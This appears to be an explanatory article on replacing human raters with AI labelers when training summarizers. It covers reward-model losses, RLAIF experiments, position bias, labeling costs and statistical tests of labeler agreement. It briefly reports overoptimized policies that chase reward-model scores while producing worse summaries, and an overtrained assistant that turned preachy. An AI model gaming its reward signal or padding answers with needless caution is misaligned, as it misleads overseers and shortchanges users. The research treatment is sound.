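# AI-generated preference labels in place of human raters for training summarizers

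## How summarizers are trained on human judgments, and why models were asked to judge instead

In automatic summarization, a computer writes a short version of a longer text. Current summarizers are large language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models on comparisons as well as examples. For each comparison, a rater reads a source text and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

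Paid human raters supplied these labels at first, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Starting in 2022, developers began asking a language model, called an AI labeler, to judge instead. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The change matters because a summarizer trained on preference labels learns to produce whatever its raters tended to pick, including mistakes they overlooked.

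A summary can assert something its source does not support, which is a failure of faithfulness, or leave out something that matters, which is a failure of coverage. Omissions are usually harder to notice, because a rater has to remember the source to realize that anything is missing.

### From example summaries to a trained policy

Most later work follows a recipe developed at OpenAI by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with a one-line summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), so the site offers millions of posts with summaries attached. The researchers filtered these down to 123,169 posts, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (very roughly 18 to 36 words) so that differences in length would not obscure differences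 in quality. The models' input size limited posts to 512 tokens, which also meant that a rater could read a whole post in a couple of minutes.

One of the posts comes from a 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but they can't swim because of the weather. He is nervous and doesn't know what to bring or do.

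The researchers first took a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further to imitate the TL;DRs that people wrote for their own posts. The resulting model is the supervised baseline. For the beach post, a baseline with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) wrote that the author is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and is asking what to bring and do. This summary is accurate, but it omits that this is his first date, which is why he is asking.

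Stiennon and colleagues describe a weakness of training by imitation. The objective is to make the human-written text as probable as possible, which doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate bad summaries, including misleading ones. For example, the poster's own TL;DR for the beach post describes a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could easily take to mean that he is dating again after a breakup.

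The next stage brings in the comparisons. Suppose a rater looks at the baseline's summary next to another that does mention the first date, and picks the other. Thousands of such labels go into training a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the supervised baseline with a new output layer that produces one number, and trained it to minimize this loss:

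$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the one the rater preferred, so $y_{1-i}$ is the rejected summary. $D$ is the collection of labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1.

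Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their hidden scores. If the preferred summary scores 1 point above the rejected one, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss. Since only gaps matter, adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, and Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by making the original posters' TL;DRs average 0.

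The formula has no term for who supplied $i$, so a language model's choice fits into it as easily as a person's. It also has no term for the reason behind the choice. If a rater picked a summary without noticing that one of its details was false, the label enters $D$ in the same form as one chosen carefully.

In the last stage the summarizer itself, which from here on is the policy, learns to raise its score. It starts as another copy of the supervised baseline and writes summaries of many posts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The full reward for a summary also includes a penalty:

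$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, a summary that the policy is 20 times more likely to write than the baseline loses about 0.15 points. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's output, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

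The penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. As the output moves further from that text, the reward model's scores become less reliable, and continuing to train the policy to increase them produces higher scores but worse summaries. This problem is known as overoptimization.

For the beach post, the finished policy's summary included the first date, the bicycles and the nerves, but left out that the two had already met and would not be swimming. Across the test posts, human raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the TL;DRs the posters wrote 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from length, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced their advantage over the TL;DRs by about 5 points.

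### How the human labels came about

Getting good labels took a lot of management. Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. Recruits first did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

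Before reading the post, a rater wrote down what each of the two summaries seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to see once one knows the story, and it should catch problems like the line about three years in a relationship. The rater then read the post and judged which summary was better on a nine-point confidence scale. To compare raters with one another, the researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions from a common pool. They also ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

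The researchers took this care because of an earlier failure. In a 2019 project by an overlapping team, the raters liked summaries that copied from the source and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The resulting model mostly copied, and the raters thought its summaries were good while the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

In the 2020 project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement by chance would be 50%. These figures cover pairs of summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline and exclude cases where either person had no preference. Across all training labels, the researchers estimated that they agreed with raters about 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the closest pairs to about 85% for the best raters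 on the easiest pairs.

Individual raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of pairs, nearly as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Since even the researchers, who wrote the instructions, disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, a single label is weak evidence about which summary is better. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

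Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to comparisons that were difficult and subjective. Differences in taste alone are a less convincing explanation, because researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of that agreement may have come from people deferring to colleagues, but much of the original disagreement probably arose because one person had noticed something the other had missed.

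### Why developers turned to models

The most obvious reason to use models was money. The training labels took thousands of hours of raters' time, plus the researchers' own, and doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a human label for a Reddit comparison cost $0.67 and a label from the language model GPT-4 about $0.06. The human figure leaves out the cost of training raters, which was considerable for Stiennon and colleagues. The gap has since widened. *Lecture 7*, a course lecture by Lambert that cites work from 2026, puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10 and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

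Speed was another reason to use models. Human labels reflect the instructions the raters followed, so a developer who changes the definition of a good summary has to collect new labels. With an AI labeler, the developer edits the instructions and runs the labeling again.

Human judgments also cost more when the source is long. Stiennon and colleagues described an inaccurate summary of a news article as easy to notice, since "one simply has to read the original article". That is practical for a source as short as a Reddit post, but not for a novel. Lee and colleagues based their estimate of human labeling costs on a commercial rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. At that rate, comparing two summaries of a 100,000-word novel would cost about $220, almost all of it for reading the novel. Few projects could pay that thousands of times, and a rater who skimmed the novel could not tell what a summary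 had left out. Stiennon and colleagues had already said that they most wanted to apply their methods to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training models to help people evaluate them.

The first large use of AI feedback was in dialogue. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to build a chat assistant that was helpful without being harmful. They wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they gave a language model one principle at random and asked it to choose between the responses in a multiple-choice format. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The team then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure, training a single reward model on these labels together with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

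Bai and colleagues called the aim "scaling supervision". They said it requires the supervising model to become more capable as the supervised model does, and to stay aligned with its developers' intentions. They also warned that automating the judgment could obscure how decisions are made.

Their experiment could not show whether AI labels are as good as human ones. Human evaluators found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the two assistants differed in more than the labels. The new one started reinforcement learning from a model that had already trained on its own corrected answers, and the older one did not. The human labels also came from a time when raters tended to reward evasive replies, whereas the evaluators had instructions to mark evasiveness down.

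Lee and colleagues at Google ran the first direct comparison in September 2023. The first version of their paper covered only summarization. They used the same Reddit data and trained one policy on the existing human labels and another on labels from a language model. People liked the two policies' summaries equally well.

AI feedback has since become routine, though it is hard to say how large its share is. Lambert writes that it "became the default" after some early debate, and that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is consistent with this. It lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, describes further training toward the values in a written constitution, and states that Anthropic pays workers for "preference selection".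 Its account of training does not give the proportion of labels that came from people or from models.

### Extending oversight or relocating blind spots

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while the opposite is true of AI preference data. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, so it tends to average out over a large dataset. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and a reward model learns it as though it were part of what makes a summary good.

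The first half of the rule seems too favorable to human raters. The raters of 2019 consistently preferred copied sentences, and the raters for Anthropic's earlier assistant consistently rewarded evasion. More labels of the same sort would not have fixed either problem. Both are blind spots, meaning kinds of error that a rater, human or model, systematically fails to penalize.

Overseeing a summarizer means checking its summaries against their sources and penalizing it for the errors found. An AI labeler extends oversight if it catches errors that human raters miss, such as a misstated detail from page 300 of a report that nobody had time to read. It moves the blind spots if it catches some of those errors but misses errors that people would have caught. Bai and colleagues saw a somewhat similar trade-off in dialogue. Their assistant was almost never evasive, but when they trained it too long,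 its answers became preachy and padded with stock reassurances.

When an AI labeler and a human rater pick different summaries, either may have missed something. Measuring agreement with human labels doesn't show which one did, so finding out requires a check that doesn't rely on either's judgment.

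## Producing preference labels with a language model

Most AI labelers are general-purpose language models not trained specifically to judge summaries. To get a label, a developer sends the model a prompt containing the source text, the two summaries and instructions. The wording of the prompt, the order of the summaries and the way the developer interprets the answer all affect the label.

Lee and colleagues tested many of these choices on the Reddit data in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the 2024 version of their paper. Their labeler was PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. Models have improved much since then, so newer evidence matters, but most of it comes from judging answers to users' questions, not summaries.

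### From two summaries to a label

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes a prompt with instructions, the post, and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
2. The prompt ends by asking which summary is better and why. The model writes a short rationale, which averaged 61 tokens.
3. The developer sends the prompt again with the rationale attached and the ending "Preferred Summary=". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 1.
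4. The developer repeats all this with the two summaries in the opposite order.
5. The average of the two results is the label.

Suppose summary A comes first, and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. When A comes second, its rescaled probability is 0.45. Averaging over the two orders gives a label of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B.

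This is a soft label. A hard label would record only that A won. To train a reward model on soft labels, Lee and colleagues replaced the loss for a single recorded choice with a weighted version:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is A's share of the label and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. With $p = 0.625$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.625$, or $\Delta \approx 0.51$. With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training pushes the two scores apart even if the choice was close.

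Reading the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers seems worth the effort. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging over them was more accurate than taking the most probable answer in 92 of 120 cases, across four model judges and two sets of human-checked preferences about chat responses. The method requires a provider that reveals the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which is normally enough for a choice between "1" and "2".

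### Choosing the prompt and the model

Lee and colleagues compared prompts by labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the language model and the human rater chose the same summary. They used between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, all with highly confident human ratings, so agreement on the full dataset would probably be lower.

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
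| Basic instructions | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% | – |
| Basic, with rationale | 77.5% | – | – | – |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 69.8% |
| Detailed, with rationale | 78.0% | 77.4% | 76.8% | – |

With that many pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so chance could easily explain the half-point differences but not the drop to 69.8%.

Under the basic instructions, the labeler simply picks the better summary. The detailed instructions resemble human raters' guidelines and define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They raised agreement by 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization benefits because it is complicated to judge. Detailed instructions had mixed effects when the same labeler judged dialogue.

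Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. To check that they hadn't chosen a bad one, the researchers tried ten different examples, one at a time, with the basic instructions. The best reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. The researchers suspect that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it.

Asking for a rationale raised agreement by 1.4 points when the labeler had the basic instructions and by 0.6 points when it had the detailed ones. But in one published case, the labeler gave a false reason for a reasonable verdict. The poster worries about a long-distance girlfriend who has not yet started college, and the first summary refers clumsily to her "lack of college graduation". The labeler rejected that summary partly because it misread the phrase as saying that she had graduated.

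Another poster has adopted kittens with a parasite. One summary specifies that the parasite is Giardia, which Lee and colleagues describe as a hallucination, a detail the summarizer made up. The labeler called this summary accurate and preferred it. When the researchers had the labeler write a more random rationale, it attributed the Giardia diagnosis to the other summary and praised that summary's coverage for including it. The labeler didn't penalize the invented detail in either rationale, though two rationales can't show how often this happens.

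The standard rationales in both cases also begin with the verdict. Because a model writes one token at a time, the reasons that follow cannot influence that verdict. A labeler that has written "Summary 2 is better" is also unlikely to then answer "1".

One possible remedy is to sample several rationales and average the results. Lee and colleagues tried this with 16 rationales per order at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Agreement fell from 78.0% with the single standard rationale to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0. Using 4 rationales instead of 16 made almost no difference. If random variation between rationales had been the main problem, 16 should have done better than 4, so the drop more likely came from worse rationales.

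Newer results on rationales are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that rationales helped in most tests where the judge chose between two responses, though not when GPT-4o judged one of the two datasets. When the judge scored each response separately, rationales usually made its judgments worse. After writing a rationale for one answer, the model put nearly all its probability on that answer, so the probabilities no longer showed when a decision was close.

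Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, saw the same effect in a pipeline that labels chat responses with a large model from the Qwen 3 family. The judge scored the better response strictly higher in 76.70% of pairs without written reasoning and 73.54% with it, and reasoning made labeling about 15 times slower. They decided against reasoning. Speed seems a better argument for that choice than accuracy, because ties complicate the accuracy comparison. With reasoning, 11.3% of pairs were ties and the judge picked the wrong response in about 15%. Without it, there were no ties and the judge was wrong in about 23%.

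Model size affected agreement with human raters more than any sensible change to the prompt did. The largest PaLM 2 model reached 78.0% agreement, the small one 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. The smaller models did worse partly because their choices depended more on the order of the summaries.

### Position bias

A labeler has position bias if it tends to favor a summary because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by swapping the two summaries and counting how often the labeler chose the same position again, and therefore a different summary. This happened in 18% of pairs with the largest model, 21% with the small one and 56% with the extra-small one. In these cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small models chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time.

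Position bias is still common in newer models but varies widely between them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, tested three inexpensive models on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with ties allowed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders in 106 pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 300, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 795, where it chose the second summary in all but one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar spread for general answers. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Order sensitivity also depends on the task and on how close the comparison is (*DIAL*, 2026), so a developer should measure it on the data to be labeled.

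Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of a favored position, but some of the information about quality goes with it. The model used by Zhang and colleagues makes this easy to see. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's:

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

$\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds when A comes first, and $\ell_{BA}$ is the log-odds when B does. $\theta$ is how strongly the judge prefers A for its content, and $\beta$ is how strongly it favors the first position (negative if it favors the second). In the earlier example, the shares of 0.80 and 0.45 correspond to log-odds of 1.39 and −0.20. Averaging these cancels the position effect and gives 0.59, which converts back to a share of 0.64 for A, close to the 0.625 from averaging probabilities.

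Now suppose the effect of position is five times as strong and the effect of content is unchanged. A's share is 0.99 when it comes first and 0.03 when it comes second, for an average of 0.51. A still wins, as it should, but the label is almost a tie and the reward model learns very little from it. Averaging the log-odds would still give 0.64 if position has an equal and opposite effect in the two orders. Zhang and colleagues show this mathematically, but they couldn't test it on individual pairs because the judges in their experiments gave verdicts without probabilities.

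Asking for a rationale makes the model's judgments depend more on the order of the responses, because it writes a new rationale for each order and can commit firmly to opposite conclusions. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses in both orders, asking for a rationale more than doubled the average squared difference between the two judgments on one dataset.

Neither kind of averaging can supply a judgment that the model never made. If a labeler ignores the content and always picks the second summary, its label averaged across both orders will be 0.5 for every pair. The extra-small PaLM 2 model may have behaved this way on some pairs. If its labels were no better than chance on the 56% of pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, it must have agreed with the raters on about 79% of the others to reach 62.7% overall.

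When a model's verdict changes with the order of the two responses, its probabilities often still contain some information about which response is better. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of combining the orders with Llama 3.1 8B. Taking a verdict from each order and treating contradictions as ties gave 56.7% accuracy, with ties counted as half right. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, the model was usually a little more confident in the order where it picked the better response.

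### Other forms a label can take

A judge that must answer "1" or "2" cannot label two summaries as equally good. Zhang and colleagues prove that no number of these forced choices can reveal how often the judge would have called a tie, because any rate of ties is compatible with the same split between the two answers. Allowing ties would provide this information but would not necessarily make the labels more accurate. Wang and colleagues got the best results overall with two options and somewhat worse results with three or five.

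The judge can also score one summary at a time, which avoids any effect from the order of the summaries. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 and took the average weighted by probability:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid y, x)$$

They rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1 and used it directly as the reward during training, without a reward model. A developer can also use this kind of score to produce a preference label by scoring both summaries and comparing the scores.

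The weighted average matters because whole-number scores often tie. If a judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4, the most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost in whole-number scores as a major source of inconsistency between scores and direct comparisons. On a nine-point scale without rationales, Wang and colleagues found that the most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages identified the better response in about 70% of those ties. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared responses directly, while the smaller models often did better when they scored each response separately.

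An overall score mixes different kinds of error, so some developers ask for several scores. Melikidze and colleagues have their judge rate each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. They average the four scores and prefer the response with the higher average. For summaries, the natural criteria are faithfulness and coverage.

A worked example in Lee and colleagues' prompts shows why separate scores for accuracy and coverage are useful. It compares two summaries of a post asking whether to wish a former best friend a happy birthday. The first summary gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 6 for coverage. The second gets 8 for coverage but only 4 for accuracy, because it wrongly says that the poster broke off a period of no contact. The first is marked as the preferred summary, but a label that records only this preference leaves out the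 second summary's better coverage. With separate scores, the developer can decide how much weight to give each quality. Here the first summary wins unless coverage counts for more than two and a half times as much as accuracy.

A checklist divides the judgment further, into yes-or-no questions. For the beach post from the Reddit data, the questions might be whether the summary mentions the first date, the bicycles, the poster's nerves, the earlier meeting and the weather that rules out swimming. The trained policy's summary would get three out of five. Another question could be whether the summary contains anything the post doesn't support. The developer can read each answer as a probability too. For a judge that checks whether reasoning is correct, *Auditing the Judge* defines this probability as the total probability of all the tokens that mean "yes" divided by the total for "yes" and "no"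 together.

Checklists make omissions easier to catch, because the judge looks for specific facts and doesn't have to notice that something is missing. But if a language model writes the checklist and leaves out an important fact, the judge will not penalize a summary for omitting it.

A rubric describes what a summary must do to earn each score. Scoring with a rubric can also introduce position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges' scores depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores and, when one prompt covers several criteria, on the order of those criteria. The proposed remedy is to repeat the judgment with the options in different orders, so that each option appears equally often in each position, and combine the results. Like swapping the order of summaries in a pair, this requires extra runs.

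### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues based their estimate of $0.06 per AI label on what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in September 2023, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. An average prompt had 830 tokens and the rationale 61, and each label needs both orders:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

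The $0.67 cost of a human label is Google's price per word multiplied by 304, the average number of words in a post and its two summaries.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the training of raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeler. The comparison also uses GPT-4's price, although PaLM 2 produced the labels. It counts the prompt once for each order of the summaries, while the procedure sends it twice, first to get the rationale and then to get the probabilities. Counting both would raise the cost of an AI label to about $0.11. The human estimate covers one rater, and a majority vote of three would triple it. None of this changes the conclusion that the AI label was several times cheaper.

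Lambert's more recent figures put the ratio at 100 or more. If output still costs twice as much as input, Lambert's upper limit of a cent per AI label works out to roughly $5 per million input tokens for a prompt of the size above, compared with $30 in 2023.

The cost rises almost in proportion to the source's length. The table repeats the calculation for a source of 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words), plus 500 tokens for the instructions and summaries. The 2023 figure is hypothetical because Lee and colleagues limited their labeler's input to 4,096 tokens.

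| | Reddit post | 100,000-token source |
|---|---|---|
| AI label at 2023 prices | $0.06 | $6.04 |
| AI label at $5 per million input tokens | just under $0.01 | $1.01 |
| Human label at 2023 prices | $0.67 | about $165 |

At the lower AI price, 60,000 labels (about as many as in the original Reddit dataset) would cost less than $600 for Reddit posts and about $60,000 for the long sources. At 2023 prices, the AI labeler is about 12 times cheaper than human raters for Reddit posts and 27 times cheaper for the long sources. The gap is smaller for Reddit posts because instructions make up about half of the short prompt, and the estimate for human raters doesn't include the cost of reading them.

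Separate scores and checklists can multiply the cost of labeling when the source is long, since a developer who asks ten questions in ten prompts pays for the source ten times. The developer can save money by putting several questions in one prompt, though their order may affect the answers. Many providers also offer a discount when a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one. If the source comes before the summaries and questions, as in Lee and colleagues' prompts, most of each later prompt qualifies for the discount.

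## Checking model labels against human labels

The usual check on an AI labeler is its labeler agreement with people who have already judged the same pairs. Lee and colleagues computed it over $N$ pairs as:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P_{ij} = h_i\Big]$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability the labeler assigns to summary $j$ of pair $i$, and $h_i$ is the summary the human rater picked. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labeler gives the rater's choice the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The formula turns soft labels into hard ones, so a label of 0.625 for summary A counts the same as a label of 0.99. Agreement therefore does not measure whether the labeler's confidence is justified, although the reward model learns from that confidence.

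### Whether 78% is a good score

Lee and colleagues' best AI labeler matched human preferences 78.0% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had reported 73% to 77% agreement among people, and Lee and colleagues concluded from the comparison that the model did well in absolute terms.

The model's test was easier, though. All its pairs had highly confident human ratings (1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale), while Stiennon and colleagues describe no such filter for the human figures in their appendix.

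The same appendix gives a rough human benchmark for confident pairs. For each rater, the researchers chose a confidence threshold above which they expected the rater's choices to match their own 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues used one cutoff for everyone, so the two sets of pairs differ, but 80% is a fairer benchmark than 73% or 77%. By that standard, the labeler did about as well as a researcher or slightly worse.

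Agreement also depends heavily on which summaries are in the pairs. Two researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was the poster's own TL;DR and the other came from a supervised baseline. That 15-point gap is larger than the gap between any two prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests. A model's agreement score is therefore informative only alongside a human score on the same kind of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues made one such comparison, on news articles. Their larger reward model, which had never trained on news, matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, and raters matched each other 66.9%.

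### Why agreement has a ceiling

Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that two raters each identify it 85% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

A perfect labeler would agree with either rater on only 85% of pairs, because it would disagree whenever the rater made a mistake.

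These numbers are close to the real ones. Raters in the Reddit project agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. If their mistakes were independent, each rater was right about 83% of the time, so a perfect labeler would agree with a rater's label about 83% of the time. If the mistakes were concentrated on difficult pairs, that figure would be lower.

Below the ceiling, the score depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. If $e$ is the labeler's error rate and $s$ is the share of pairs that both get wrong, agreement with an 85% accurate rater is $0.85 - e + 2s$. An agreement of 78% is then compatible with very different labelers:

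| Share of the rater's mistakes that the labeler repeats | Labeler's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 90% |
| Half | 78% |
| All | 63% |

Agreement with human raters cannot show that a labeler is better than those raters. If two labelers are equally accurate, the one that repeats more of the raters' mistakes gets the higher agreement score.

Comparing the labeler with a majority of several raters helps somewhat. If three raters are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In the Reddit project, a majority of three matched researchers on 77% of pairs, close to the roughly 78% expected if mistakes were independent, so the raters probably shared few mistakes that the researchers didn't also make. But if raters and researchers tend to overlook the same kind of error, it could not be detected from these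 figures.

### A statistical test for replacing a rater

A developer may only need a model that labels well enough to replace one human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal test of this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the model judge the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher then sets one person aside and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.

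Suppose Ann and Ben prefer summary A, Carla prefers B, and the model prefers A. If we set Carla aside and compare her and the model with the other two, the model matches both and Carla matches neither, so the model does better. If we set Ann aside instead, she and the model each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats person $j$ if a t-test shows with statistical significance that:

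$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is than human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can pass even if experts outperform it noticeably more often than it outperforms them, so passing means that the model is an acceptable substitute given its price.

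The test assumes that the other raters' answers are a good approximation of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose between categories, a judge that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. A labeler that catches an error most raters missed is therefore penalized. Weak raters are also easy to beat, so they ask anyone using the test to describe the raters and report how well the raters agreed.

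For summarization, Calderon and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source (faithfulness), fluency and relevance. None of the six models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on the four qualities combined, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did pass when the prompt included four rated examples. In separate tests of each quality, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency.

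The results for consistency (faithfulness) show how the test can mislead. The experts gave the top score 89% of the time, while most of the models gave it about 30% of the time. Only Mistral 7B passed, and it also gave mostly top scores. Across all four qualities, its ratings had only a 0.12 correlation with the experts' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So a judge can pass the consistency test by rating nearly every summary highly. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer ratings. The other models may have been finding real errors or just using the scale more harshly, and comparing their scores with the experts' can't show which.

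The original test needs the same people to judge every item, which is unusual for preference labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It then replaces one human label per item with the model's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if the researcher can be statistically confident that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%.

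On SummEval, the all-human panels had an alpha of 0.60, so the default margin allows a drop to 0.56. Panels that included Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65, while those with GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.54, below the limit. Newer models can therefore agree with expert raters more than another expert would, but not all do. Across 20 varied datasets, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs when they reasoned before answering, and in 47% with the best prompt for each pair.

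One of the datasets, a set of small photographs that people label with 94% accuracy, has known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with people.

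Neither team tested the Reddit comparisons. Agreement of 72% on a two-way choice corresponds to an alpha of about 0.44, above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend. But most of the Reddit pairs have only one human label, and the test requires three.

### Errors that human raters let through

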